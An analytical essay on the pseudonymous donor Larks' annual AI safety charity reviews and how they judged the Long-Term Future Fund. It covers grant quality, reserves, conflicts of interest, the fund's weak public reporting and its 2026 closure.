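# Larks' assessments of the Long-Term Future Fund as an AI safety giving option

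## The reviewer, the review and the fund

From 2016 to 2021, a donor using the pseudonym Larks published a long annual review of research on AI safety (the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe) and of the organisations doing it. The reviews appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism (EA) movement, and on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Larks also assessed the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pooled money from many donors and let a small group of managers decide who should get it. Larks had doubts about the fund in 2017 and 2018, was giving to it by 2020, and chose it for that year's donation in 2021, but complained that its managers told donors too little. The managers stepped back and closed the fund in 2026, as they announced in *Closing the LTFF*.

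### How Larks judged an organisation

Larks compared the job to that of GiveWell, which researches global health charities for donors, and to that of a securities analyst. The second comparison is better, because Larks came from institutional investment (the 2018 review mentions a new job at a hedge fund) and the entries read like an analyst's notes on a company, covering what the organisation published and spent, how much cash it has left, and who has joined or left. Larks' stated aim in 2021 was for the review to let someone who had ignored the field all year choose a charity about as well as anyone could without interviewing the researchers.

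Larks' basic step was to read what an organisation had produced in twelve months and compare it with the organisation's budget. The 2021 review covered 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021. This comparison gives a rough sense of average cost-effectiveness, the research a group produces per dollar it spends. A donor wants to know what the next dollar would add, which can be very different, since a group may have done superb work and have no use for another $10,000. In 2017 Larks described the average as a starting point, to be adjusted for whatever might make further money more or less useful.

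Reserves are the main adjustment. In the later reviews Larks divided an organisation's cash and pledged funding by its budget for the coming year, which gives the number of years it could run without raising more. A lower number means a more urgent need. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research groups, had about $2.4 million at the end of 2021 and planned to spend about $2 million in 2022, so it had 1.2 years of reserves. In 2018 Larks was sceptical of charities that wanted more than a year of reserves, but by 2020 had raised the threshold to about eighteen months. Larks argued that a charity with a year's money in December will raise more before it runs out, and that an organisation with large reserves has less reason to convince donors of its value. The 2018 review also used a different formula, which first subtracted funding already committed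 for the year from the budget and so makes the same cash appear to last longer. Larks called the figures suggestive only, which seems right.

In 2017 and 2018, Larks admitted to having failed to "reduce charity selection to a science" and to having weighed output against resources subjectively. That first year, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small and prolific group, spent about $117,000, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does abstract mathematical work on AI, spent roughly $1.9 million. Larks made significant donations to both, choosing the small group for its output per dollar and MIRI because Larks thought hardly anyone else would do that work.

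Larks gave papers far more weight than anything else. They are easier to measure than outreach, where nobody can say who deserves credit for a rise in public interest. Larks also believed that progress would come from persuading AI researchers, mainly through good technical work. Larks gave workshops little weight because a good workshop should lead to papers, which a reviewer can read.

A grantmaking fund fits this scheme poorly, since it publishes no research of its own. Larks gave the LTFF one line among the year's other news in 2017 and a paragraph in 2018. It had its own entry from 2019, which in 2020 and 2021 was listed under "capital allocators", organisations that pass money on to others. Larks joked there that a donor who finds it too hard to evaluate organisations can turn to the "dramatically simpler" problem of evaluating the organisations that evaluate organisations. A fund is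 in fact hard to evaluate, because its output is its grants, whose results arrive years later and depend mostly on the people who did the work. Its bank balance is money waiting to be granted, so a runway figure would mean little, and Larks gave none for the fund in 2020 or 2021. Larks could still look at the grants one by one and at the people choosing them.

### Track records and impressions of people

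Larks wrote that many funders follow a sort of "Great Man theory of investment", in which they find somebody very clever who understands the problem and back that person. Larks saw a lot of merit in this approach but believed in it less than those funders did, and attributed the difference to a background in institutional investment, where historical results carry more weight. Larks worried that funders who rely on impressions will overpay good talkers and their own friends. Also, an individual donor can't easily fund an individual researcher.

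Judging by past output puts new organisations at a disadvantage, because all their value lies in the future. Larks accepted this and defended the approach by analogy to company finance. A startup first raises money from investors who know the founders. Once it has results that strangers can verify, it can sell shares to a larger and less expert public. Larks argued that insiders should likewise fund new charities, and ordinary donors should come in later. Even insiders, Larks added, should rely on results more than they do, to correct for their own biases. As a concession to the opposing view, Larks began asking organisations who had recently joined or left them, and found them much more willing to mention arrivals than departures.

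Judging organisations by their published research is hard to fault as a default for a donor with no inside knowledge, but it assumes that the reviewer can tell good research from bad and that the research is available to read. Either assumption may be wrong. Larks did not generally check the proofs in papers, and admitted finding technical work harder to evaluate than wordy strategy pieces, despite believing it much more valuable. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal by default, and Larks, who had donated to it for many years, stopped, saying that a donation was impossible "in good faith" without disclosure. Larks acknowledged that this was an uncomfortable position. Some safety research may be dangerous to publish, and refusing to fund secret work gives researchers a reason to reveal it, but donors who do fund it have no protection against charlatans.

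The LTFF's managers were closer to the school of thought that Larks distrusted. According to *Closing the LTFF*, part of the fund's thesis was to rely on the judgement of people who spent most of their time on the sort of work they wanted grantees to do, and only a minority of it on grants. The post attributes the fund's track record mostly to "particular people's judgement". If that is right, a donor who follows Larks' rule and studies the fund's past grants is studying the choices of certain managers, and has to check whether those managers are still there, since quite often they had left.

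Larks' own choice of charity appears at the end of each review in rot13, a code that replaces every letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet, so that "LTFF" becomes "YGSS". Readers can easily decode it by applying the same shift again or using a free website. Larks encoded the choice so that readers could reach their own conclusions first, which by 2020 Larks "strongly" recommended. This fits a worry from the 2017 review that too much of the field's money depended on one well-informed person's opinion. If readers had simply copied Larks' choice, the same problem would have arisen on a smaller scale.

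### What Larks declared

Larks relied mostly on public information for the reviews and emailed the organisations a few simple questions. Larks thought this less biased than using inside information, which favours whoever the reviewer knows socially, and readers can check most of the evidence. But Larks missed whatever people discussed in private documents. The fund was a partial exception by 2021, because its managers had privately shown Larks material that other donors could not see.

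Larks also sent organisations drafts of the sections about them. The LTFF was among the thirteen that received one in 2020 and the more than twenty that did in 2021. Larks had also asked the fund for feedback in 2019, but the managers didn't send their corrections before the review was published, and posted them underneath it instead. Showing drafts is a good way to catch wrong numbers, but it also gives the subject of a criticism a chance to soften it, and an outsider cannot tell from the published text whether that happened.

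The conflicts of interest are more serious. In the earlier reviews Larks disclosed a summer fellowship at MIRI, brief volunteering at Giving What We Can (then part of the organisation that ran the LTFF), a job application to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and friends at many of the groups under review. In 2018 Larks told readers worried about bias to give extra weight to the groups where Larks had no friends. The 2020 review added that Larks' wife had done contract work for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area. These disclosures are specific enough for a reader to adjust for the possible bias.

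In 2021 Larks, who had criticised others for laxity about conflicts of interest, reported having accumulated many of them and said that another ethical constraint ruled out disclosing them all individually. Larks warned readers to assume a possible conflict with any organisation in the review. In the coded paragraph at the end, Larks repeated the warning and said that the choice of donation was not a recommendation "or anything of the sort".

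Larks' independence is therefore hardest to judge in 2021, the year Larks' verdict on the fund was most favourable. But Larks had already decided to give to the fund in 2020, "again" in the review's wording, when the declared ties were few and specific. Larks therefore favoured the fund before having undisclosed conflicts, or at least before reporting any. This doesn't establish that the 2021 decision was independent, but it is sensible to take Larks at face value and treat the decision as one informed person's choice, whose reasons a reader can examine separately.

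### The fund and how it made grants

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that builds the effective altruism movement, set up the LTFF in 2017 as one of four EA Funds. The other three covered global health and development, animal welfare, and the effective altruism community itself. CEA's *Introducing the EA Funds* describes a plan in which donors would choose which cause to support, using an online tool if they were unsure, and a manager who followed the field would pick the charities. The philanthropy magazine Alliance reported CEA's argument that experts would guide the money, that it would move faster than a big foundation's, and that pooling would concentrate capital. Donors also got a tax benefit, because CEA was a registered charity in both Britain and the United States and could pass their gifts on.

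At first the LTFF had a single manager, Nick Beckstead, who was also a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. The 2017 worry about a well-informed person referred to him. Larks thought highly of him and called him probably the most important funder of AI safety work, but did not want the field's vitality to depend on one individual, "even if that person is awesome". After complaints on the EA Forum that the fund was hardly making any grants, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) put a committee in charge in 2018. CEA conceded in *EA Funds*, an update for donors, that it had not given the platform enough resources throughout the project.

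EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) describes the committee's spring grant round that year. The managers took applications for about a month, then reopened the round for another two weeks after an unexpected gift of about $715,000. They chose the grants through a mix of independent voting and discussion aimed at consensus.

The fund managers' decisions were formally only recommendations, since CEA had to approve each grant before it was paid. The managers' write-up, *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), lists awards worth $923,150, while EA Funds reported paying out $875,150 to 21 grantees, which is $48,000 less. A recommendation could fail to become a grant for several reasons. CEA could reject it on its merits. Sometimes there was no clear way to fit a project within CEA's charitable purposes, and the managers then worked with the applicant on a solution, treating that help as separate from their view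 of the project's quality. Applicants occasionally dropped their plans. In one case, a private donor paid for a grant to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, while CEA was still deciding.

The fund had five unpaid managers in 2020, including Matt Wage, who led it, and Asya Bergal and Adam Gleave, who had just joined. By the end of 2021, Bergal led the fund, and the other managers were Gleave, Oliver Habryka and Evan Hubinger. Wage had become an adviser, Helen Toner had left, and several part-time managers had helped during the year. Managers could now take a salary, which CEA paid from an Open Philanthropy grant, and applicants no longer had to wait for a funding round. Larks knew Bergal and Habryka reasonably well and expected all four managers to make good grants and the turnover to continue.

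Over the same period the fund became more independent of CEA. By 2021 EA Funds ran its own operations, though it still reported to CEA's board, and Larks understood that CEA's approval of grants had become closer to a formality. Larks regretted this a little, because the only veto that Larks knew of had stopped a grant that was widely agreed to be bad. EA Funds later rejoined CEA, as *EA Funds and CEA are merging* announced.

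Counting vetoes probably understates CEA's influence. Grants to individuals, to for-profit companies or for work close to politics can be legally awkward for a charity, and one of the last managers recalled in *Closing the LTFF* gradually "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". If a manager sets an application aside for that reason, it doesn't count as a veto, and a donor reading the list of grants cannot tell that it existed.

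## Judging the grants

### Idle money and a new committee

Larks wrote in 2017 that the fund had made one "smallish" grant related to AI safety and kept the other 96% of its money. A year later, Larks recalled that the fund had not seemed to make grants at all. That is a slight exaggeration, but there were hardly any grants to judge.

Other donors had noticed the idle money too. In January 2018 Henry Stanley, who had given through EA Funds, listed the funds' balances in *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*. The LTFF held $348,167, and the four funds together held about $1.1 million. CEA told Stanley that managers had wide discretion over timing and tended to make large, infrequent payments. Stanley's second post that year, *How to improve EA Funds*, estimated the cost of the delay using a figure from EA organisations, which had said that they valued a donation in a year's time at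 12% less than the same donation now. At that rate, leaving $348,167 in the bank for a year costs about $42,000, which is more than most of the grants the fund made to individuals in 2019.

Evan Gaensbauer, another writer on the EA Forum, joined the criticism, and during 2018 CEA replaced the manager and committed to regular rounds. Before then, the fund had granted some of the money. The Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2018* (2018) lists a total of $917,000 for five organisations, paid jointly with the fund for the EA community. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (2018) names the new managers as Alex Zhu, Helen Toner, Matt Fallshaw, Matt Wage and Oliver Habryka. They made four grants totalling $95,500 in a round they rushed to finish before the end-of-year giving season. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018), they had about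 $120,000 available and didn't spend it all because they lacked the time to evaluate many promising applications.

Larks doubted that new managers and a timetable would solve the underlying problem. CEA had presented the fund as having a lower barrier to giving than Open Philanthropy. The fund's manager worked at Open Philanthropy and presumably came across plenty of projects that fell short of its bar. Larks reasoned that the manager would have funded those projects if the fund's bar were lower. He mostly hadn't, so the bar was probably no lower, and a bigger committee wouldn't change that. Larks allowed that more managers might find more uncontroversial things to fund.

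I think the argument wrongly assumes that a grant that wasn't made was rejected. Evaluating a $20,000 grant to a stranger can take as long as evaluating a $2 million grant to an organisation the funder already knows, so someone who can make the larger grant has little reason to spend an afternoon on the smaller one. If that is why the grants weren't made, the fund lacked time to evaluate them, which a committee can supply.

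The 2019 rounds mostly support the second explanation. The managers paid out $875,150 in the spring and $415,697 in August. A third round in November, which the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) puts at $466,000 for 15 grantees, was not yet public when Larks wrote that year's review. The three rounds totaled 49 grants and nearly $1.76 million. The managers had asked for applications, so they heard from people a foundation officer might never meet. They also funded some controversial ideas, as the more than 180 comments under the April write-up show.

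Some of Larks' doubt still holds, because a fund that waits for applications can only be as good as the applications it receives. Habryka complained in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) that he could choose among applicants but could do little to get new projects started, and that he could think of many projects he would rather fund. He estimated, very roughly, that the August round was 25% less cost-effective than April's. By the end of 2020 he planned to step back from part of the work because he thought the marginal opportunities had become less valuable. Yet the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) reports three times as many applications as in the previous round and twice as many that the managers scored highly, so there were more good applications even though the average had got worse.

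### The 2019 grants and CEA's veto

In 2019 Larks dropped most of the earlier scepticism. The old fund had made only a few, rather conservative grants, while the new one was backing a much wider range of projects, many of which an individual donor could not have reached. Larks thought most of the grants were at least plausibly valuable and many were "quite good indeed".

Larks gave this verdict on the whole list and didn't discuss the grants individually, since commenters had already done so at length. Larks instead sorted them informally by type, and most liked individual research, events and platforms (presumably tools such as Metaculus, a forecasting site that received $70,000 in April). Larks was "somewhat sceptical" of paying people to train themselves, and objected to grants to large organisations that donors could assess without help. The 2020 and 2021 reviews repeat these preferences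 almost word for word.

Larks gave no reason for the doubt about training grants, but it fits the rest of the method. A research grant should produce something a reviewer can read, while a training grant may produce nothing to review for years, and by then other people have usually paid for part of the person's education as well. In EA Funds' April report, Habryka argued for one such grant of $10,000 for study before a doctorate. He said that newcomers on a conventional academic path could easily go straight into making AI more capable, and that time to think about safety first was worth funding. But he also called the grant probably the recommendation he was least confident about, and he hadn't found time to look into the applicant's references in detail.

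Larks referred readers to a similar count by Gaensbauer, who had judged that nobody else would have found 20 of the 23 grants recommended in April. Those 20 were worth $673,150 of the $923,150 total, or 73%. Leaving out four that several commenters had disputed lowered the share to 58%. The three he excluded from the start were the grants to established organisations, so the figure measures how much of the money went to other recipients, and Larks read it that way. It can't show that nobody else would have funded the 20, and private donors soon funded two of them.

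Those two grants account for the whole $48,000 difference between the 23 grants the managers recommended and the 21 the fund paid. One was $28,000 to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan-fiction novel that teaches scientific thinking, to medallists at mathematics olympiads. A private donor paid for the books before CEA had decided. The other was $20,000 for somebody working to prevent burnout among effective altruists and people working on existential risk. That request didn't meet the legal requirements for a grant to an individual. The applicant revised it, the managers recommended it again in the next round, and CEA declined it as outside the fund's historical scope. A donor who knew of the application then funded it personally.

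The second case is almost certainly the grant Larks complained about in 2019. Without naming it, Larks objected that the managers had resubmitted a proposal after "harsh and accurate criticism" on the forum, and feared that some of the money might go to sinecures for people in the community. Larks put the grant at 1.3% of the year's recommendations, which matches a grant of $20,000.

The fear had some basis. In April, Zhu recommended three grants of $30,000 for independent research, citing as a reason for each that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to the applicant. He had co-founded a company with one of them. In August he wrote up four grants and declared a personal tie in three. One recipient had been living with him, another was an old university friend, and the third was Roam Research, a note-taking company whose chief executive was a friend and former housemate. Zhu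 disclosed all these ties, and he added a second manager's opinion on the recipient who had been living with him. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and knowing somebody well is evidence about their ability. But this is the kind of judgement Larks distrusted, and an outsider can't tell from a write-up whether a friend was the strongest applicant or just the one Zhu knew best.

CEA's approval was the only outside check on such choices. Larks thought in 2019 that CEA's refusals had improved the process because, although private donors later funded all the rejected projects, the fund's donors had at least not paid for them. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was the year's largest intended recipient. The managers recommended $300,000 for it over two rounds, just over a fifth of the total, and the fund paid half of the $300,000. Larks wrote that CEA did not approve the other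 half, but the August write-up lists it among recommendations whose applicants found other money or changed their plans.

CEA's veto is better than no outside check, but there is little evidence that it often protected donors from bad grants. CEA hadn't yet decided whether to approve the books when a donor paid for them, and Larks gave no reason why CEA did not approve the CFAR grant. The remaining refusal concerned only $20,000, and although Larks called it substantive, the published reason concerned the fund's scope. To Larks' knowledge, CEA approved everything in 2020.

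### The grants of 2020 and 2021

Larks put the fund's grants for 2020 at about $1.5 million, with roughly two thirds going to AI. The largest grant was $150,000 for a doctorate by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, the independent researcher Vanessa Kosoy and MIRI each received $100,000. Larks found nothing "totally egregious". Among the grants on other long-term issues, Larks questioned only a subsidy for a therapist to move to the San Francisco Bay Area, which Larks thought belonged with the EA fund for community infrastructure. Larks also had reservations about the secrecy of a grant to an anonymous student, but not about the project.

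In 2021 the total more than tripled, to about $4.96 million by Larks' calculation. The largest grant, $572,000, was for forecasting research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues. EA Geneva, a Swiss group, received $310,000, while BERI and two doctoral students, Amon Elders and Kristaps Zilgalvis, received $250,000 each. Together these five grants made up about a third of the year's total. Larks thought none of the year's grants was significantly negative.

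Larks estimated that 66% of the fund's 2021 money went to AI, about the same as the year before. If a donor cares only about AI safety and the remaining third is worth nothing to them, the fund's AI grants have to be about one and a half times as good as the donor's own choices for the fund to do as much good per dollar. A donor who also worries about pandemics, for example, loses much less by giving to the fund.

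The 2021 review also has a figure that the earlier ones lack. Larks estimated that 85% of the dollars went to grants that Larks would have made. To get such a figure, a reviewer gives every grant a weight *w* between 0 (would not have made it) and 1 (would have), with fractions for partial agreement, multiplies each weight by the size *a* of the grant, and divides by the total:

share = (*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …)

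Of the $4.96 million, 85% is about $4.2 million, which leaves roughly $740,000 that Larks would have spent differently. The total is weighted by dollars, so a few large grants affect it a lot. If Larks had given the Tetlock grant no credit, the other grants would have needed an average weight of about 0.96 to reach 85%. Larks published only the total, so readers can't tell which grants received less than full credit.

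The number measures agreement between the managers and one reviewer, who knew two of them reasonably well and moved in the same circles. It doesn't measure results, since most of the work had barely begun. It also isn't obvious that 100% would be better. Donors delegate to people who they think know more, and if the managers do, some of their best grants will be ones the donor would have turned down. It is also easier to approve of a project on a finished list than to choose it from all the applications.

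Larks applied the same test to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn's money, and approved of 75% of about $19.4 million, compared with 85% for the LTFF. A ten-point gap between two rough estimates is weak evidence that the LTFF chose better. Larks had also seen the applications that the LTFF narrowly rejected in its May round, and found some decent projects among them. This may matter more to a donor than the 85%, because an extra donation pays for the next projects down the list.

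### What became of the early grants

Larks preferred historical results to impressions, and *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) looked for the fund's results. It examined the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, whose grantees had had at least two years to produce something. In a deliberately quick review, Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, then judged whether the project had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable. Sempere consulted few other people and followed up on only some of the grants.

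| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Five more grants, worth $195,000, are missing from the table because Sempere saw a conflict of interest. The idea for the study had come from Ozzie Gooen, who received $70,000 in the April 2019 round and served as a part-time manager of the fund in 2021.

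Larks called the retrospective excellent and read it as "generally quite positive" for the fund. That reading is reasonable for the 17 grants with known outcomes, 11 of which did at least as well as expected. But the six grants with unknown outcomes received more money than any other category in the table. The share of money that went to projects that met expectations could therefore be anywhere from 41%, if all six failed, to 76%, if all six succeeded. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is lower than the table gives by either number of grants or dollars. He found that rate intuitively disappointing but added that it might reflect the right amount of risk. One commenter instead wondered whether so many successes meant that the fund was being too cautious.

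Nobody can settle that from the table, because "expected" has no fixed meaning across projects and the categories don't reflect how much value a grant produced. People who fund risky projects often hope that a single grant will produce most of the value, but here that grant would count as one of 23. Even the successes are hard to value. The fund gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before. Sempere rated this above expectations but admitted that nobody knew whether the viewers became researchers or donors. A $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow, was rated "as successful as expected" largely on the basis of its organiser's own report. The other assessments are private, to spare the grantees, so readers can't check them.

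The study found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to perform significantly better than the rest. This supports Larks' preference for track records over impressions, although people who have published before are also easier to find in a search. The study included only one training grant, so it doesn't help in judging that kind of grant.

It also describes a committee most of whose members had since left. Of the five managers who chose the November 2018 grants, only Habryka remained at the end of 2021. Zhu left early in 2020, and the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) explained that it had looked for replacements with strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy, partly because it expected more good applications in those areas. The change in membership may well have improved the choice of grants. Larks was right to worry a little in 2020 about further changes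 of personnel.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had written a guide to working outside research organisations. Larks took from it that the LTFF had been crucial in making this a viable occupation, and considered that a "very major positive". If this is true, it matters more than the success of any particular project, because the fund would have brought people into the field who could not otherwise have afforded to stay. Wentworth was in a good position to know, but he had also received $30,000 from the fund in its November 2019 round.

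## Judging what the fund tells donors

Larks could judge the grants only because the managers published them. In 2019 Larks thought they did this well, and praised Habryka in particular for being "admirably open" in long explanations of his choices. The 2020 review linked to write-ups of all three of that year's rounds and to a public question-and-answer session with the managers. A year later Larks was "quite concerned about the lack of transparency" and thought donors had much less accurate information than before. This was partly because the fund had chosen to let grantees stay out of the public reports, and partly because of neglect, mostly of the website.

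### Anonymous grants

In 2020 the fund gave a doctoral student roughly $45,000, about 3% of the year's total, without publishing the student's name. Larks was fairly sure the grant was a good one because the managers had explained what the money was for, reported no conflicts of interest and consulted an extra reviewer from outside the fund. They also said the student had a strong track record in technical AI safety, and Larks couldn't think of anyone with such a record whom it would be a severe mistake to support.

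Those details cover most of what a donor would want to know, but donors have to take them on trust. If a manager fails to mention a friendship with a named grantee, somebody on the forum may well know about it and speak up, but nobody can do that if the grantee is anonymous. Larks objected on these grounds that anonymity undermines "the ability of the donor community to provide oversight", and added that the problem would be worse without the other details. Anonymity also rules out most later checks like Sempere's study of the early grants, which began with a search for each grantee's name.

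The managers had already been trying to reassure applicants wary of publicity. In the write-up that included the anonymous grant, they explained that they showed grantees the text before publishing it. They also offered to refer people to private donors who publish no reports. In late 2021 EA Funds let any grantee opt out of public reports, as it announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*. Larks described this as letting people apply anonymously, which is slightly misleading, because the managers still know who the applicant is, even though donors don't.

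A manager defended the change in the comments, saying that several people had told the fund they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. They might, for instance, fear for their job prospects, or not want it widely known that they needed money for mental health support. The manager hoped to make the LTFF a default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and thought funding more people was worth the loss of transparency. Larks had some sympathy with applicants, who could seem to outsiders to be "begging for money from weird people for a weird purpose".

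This is a good argument for a fund that specialises in individuals. But applicants are likely to want privacy for some of the grants that donors most dispute. On 3 December 2021 the commenter DevonFritz wrote that paying for personal mental support seemed very unlikely to be the best way to improve the long-term future, and that knowing about such grants would make a donation to the LTFF less likely. The forum had a similar argument in 2019 over the $20,000 proposal to prevent burnout. Under the new policy, the applicant could have kept a grant like that out of the reports, and critics would not have known about it.

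DevonFritz proposed publishing the type of grant without the name, so that donors might learn, for example, that $100,000 had gone to individuals' mental health in a quarter. The manager liked the idea and promised to discuss it, but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even very broad categories, and guessed that most would agree to be included. The manager also thought that the fund's earlier anonymous reports had given more detail than people would like. That detail had reassured Larks about the doctoral student, so the fund probably couldn't have fully satisfied both sides. Totals by category seem a sensible compromise, although they can't show whether a manager's friend received the money. They let donors object to a kind of grant with little loss of privacy for grantees, provided that the category contains more than one or two people.

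Another critic complained that the policy had turned the fund into a "black box" and asked for a separate option to support only projects with public reports. That option would probably have changed very little. If a fund has $5 million and wants to spend $500,000 of it on private grants, donors could reserve $4 million for public projects and the managers would still pay for the private grants out of the remaining $1 million. The restriction matters only if the unrestricted money doesn't cover the private grants.

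EA Funds replied that the vast majority of projects did not opt out of the public list and that the charity's trustees oversaw large grants. If so few opt out, donors can still learn a lot from the list, although the hidden grants may differ from the others. The trustees' oversight is less of a safeguard here, because the people with the most reason to want privacy are individuals, whose grants are usually small.

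### The website in December 2021

Larks worried more about what looked like simple carelessness. On 20 December 2021, the latest grant round on the fund's website was from April. The managers had apparently completed two more, but donors could find out about them only by asking. The website's figure for payouts "to date" was about eight months old and left out 55 grants worth around $3.5 million, which is more grants than the fund made in all of 2019.

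The missing money is about 70% of Larks' figure of $4.96 million for the year. This is a rough measure because the two periods don't match exactly, but steady spending would produce a similar share, about two thirds, in eight months. The error was also unfortunate for this fund in particular. A donor who remembered the complaints of 2018 and looked up the total would have concluded that the managers were leaving money unspent again, when they were giving it away faster than ever.

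The website did not mention the temporary managers either. Larks listed Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen and Luisa Rodriguez, as well as Jonas Vollmer ("sort of") and a non-voting adviser who had asked to remain anonymous. This omission may matter more than the wrong total, because donors can't consider managers' records or notice their ties to grantees without knowing who the managers are. If the unnamed adviser had a conflict of interest involving an unnamed grantee, donors might not be able to identify either of them.

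Larks recalled that the fund had previously published incorrect numbers on its website and misstated whether it had released information. Larks had attributed these mistakes to the fund being a small organisation run by volunteers. By 2021 the managers could draw a salary and the fund had said it intended to improve its disclosure, so Larks expected disclosure to get significantly better, but it got worse.

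The managers were handling far more money than the year before, and a careful write-up of dozens of grants takes a long time, which could explain why they had published reasons for the May round and nothing since. It doesn't explain the errors in the payout total and the list of managers, which somebody could have corrected in an afternoon. Larks had also complained for years about wrong information on other organisations' websites, so the fund was not unusual. But donors can still read a research group's papers if its website is neglected, and they have very little to go on if they can't see a fund's grants.

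None of the 18 comments under the EA Forum version of the review took up the criticism, and no manager answered it there.

### Private evidence and the comparison with MIRI

Larks gave to the fund that year anyway. In the coded paragraph, Larks conceded that the fund's public disclosure had been weak but called what the managers had shared privately "adequate". The managers had sent Larks drafts about their recent activities, which Larks thought should ideally have gone to every donor. In the same paragraph, Larks ruled out some other organisations because they hadn't disclosed enough for anyone to evaluate them.

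Larks had stopped giving to MIRI in 2018 for that reason. MIRI's staff had also been helpful in private, and Larks thanked them for being very generous with their time. But without seeing the secret research, Larks could not rule out less flattering explanations for MIRI's silence. The researchers might have failed to produce anything publishable, might enjoy believing they had exciting secrets, or might even be doing something bad and not want to get caught. Conversation can't settle these doubts, because people in any of these positions could give a friendly and intelligent account of themselves.

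Larks had enough information to judge the LTFF's grants directly. This is the main difference from MIRI's case, and a good reason for Larks to have treated the two differently. The fund was also only months behind on its reporting, after two years of fairly full reports, and many of its grantees would go on to publish work under their own names. MIRI had adopted secrecy as a lasting policy. By 2020 Larks thought well of MIRI's people and the little they released, but wouldn't back a large organisation that had gone "many years" without tangible evidence.

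Larks stopped donating to MIRI partly because of its lack of disclosure, but also because of its large budget and reserves. MIRI planned to spend around $4.8 million in 2019 and had about a year and a half of expenses in reserve. Even if MIRI had been fully open, small donors would have had less reason to give to it than they once had.

Larks took seriously both MIRI's worry about publishing dangerous ideas and the fund's worry about embarrassing its applicants, so their motives for secrecy are not a reason to judge them differently. Ordinary donors were also in a similar position with each. Someone relying on the fund's website in December 2021 could not see most of what it had paid for that year, much as a donor to MIRI could not see most of its research. By the standard Larks applied in 2018, a donor looking at the fund had good grounds to email the managers with questions, or to wait.

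In 2018 Larks considered a way round this problem, in which major donors would read an organisation's secret work and, if it was good, endorse it for smaller donors to rely on. Larks objected that if MIRI had such an arrangement, it had not disclosed it. In 2021 Larks more or less played this role for the LTFF. But an endorsement is only as reliable as the person who gives it, and Larks had undisclosed conflicts of interest that year. A reader who trusts Larks has some evidence that the fund's hidden grants were respectable, though weaker evidence than Larks had.

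### Reporting after 2021

The fund kept publishing write-ups after 2021, including *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, though less thoroughly than in its early days. EA Funds also kept a public database of grants. The published grants for the third quarter of 2023 include $52,200 to an anonymous recipient for a six-month extension at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, to work on a paper about disempowerment. This is more informative than the totals by category that DevonFritz had asked for, because donors can see the amount and purpose of the individual grant. They still can't tell whether the paper appeared, or who chose the recipient and why.

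By then applicants were also complaining about communication. In 2023 the managers were unsure how much money they would have, and put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met their standard. Someone commenting on the April 2023 write-up had just spoken to an applicant who knew nothing about this. Another applicant had sent two emails in four months without a reply, and a manager apologised and admitted that the fund had missed them. Pay had evidently not solved the problem Larks noticed in 2021, that the fund could choose grants faster than it could tell people about them. More staff might have helped, but Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, wrote in *EA Funds organisational update Open Philanthropy matching* that he had struggled to hire fund managers and expected difficulty replacing the LTFF's chair.

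People gave despite the weak reporting, and by 21 December 2023 donors had used up all $3.5 million that Open Philanthropy had offered in matching money for the fund. They could also rely on someone else's evaluation. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* records that the organisation evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on the fund for its own recommendations. Larks had wanted insiders to provide this kind of assurance, and it now came from an organisation rather than one pseudonymous donor, although Giving What We Can had once belonged to CEA.

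The managers did not give disclosure as a reason for stepping back in 2026. *Closing the LTFF* told donors where the remaining money would go: about $2.8 million to existing applications and other longtermist projects, and $0.9 million to a successor at EA Funds. The document was slightly careless, leaving a placeholder for the successor's name in one sentence, but it was frank about an obvious conflict of interest. Most of the $2.8 million would pass through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had just started, and the platform agreed to waive its 5% fees. One commenter welcomed this but pointed out that the larger risk was bias in who received the money, since many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people awarding it. The commenter thought this was inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

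The LTFF's successor has promised to be more open with donors. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, its team promises to be "transparent by default", with quarterly reports that break down the grants by cause and size and explain a representative selection. The team will leave a grant out of the database only if it and the grantee agree that the work should stay private, and will still count that grant in the published totals. The LTFF let grantees choose whether their grants stayed private, and its manager had been reluctant to include them in even broad totals without their consent. The new fund also has a full-time head. The team promised its first report before the end of 2026 and asked readers to judge the fund by its reports rather than by the announcement.

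## Giving through the fund or directly

### Reaching people a small donor cannot

Larks gave through the fund in 2021 despite its weak public disclosure. The main reason had hardly changed since 2019: the fund paid individuals and small projects, and in 2020 Larks knew of no other practical way for small donors to do that.

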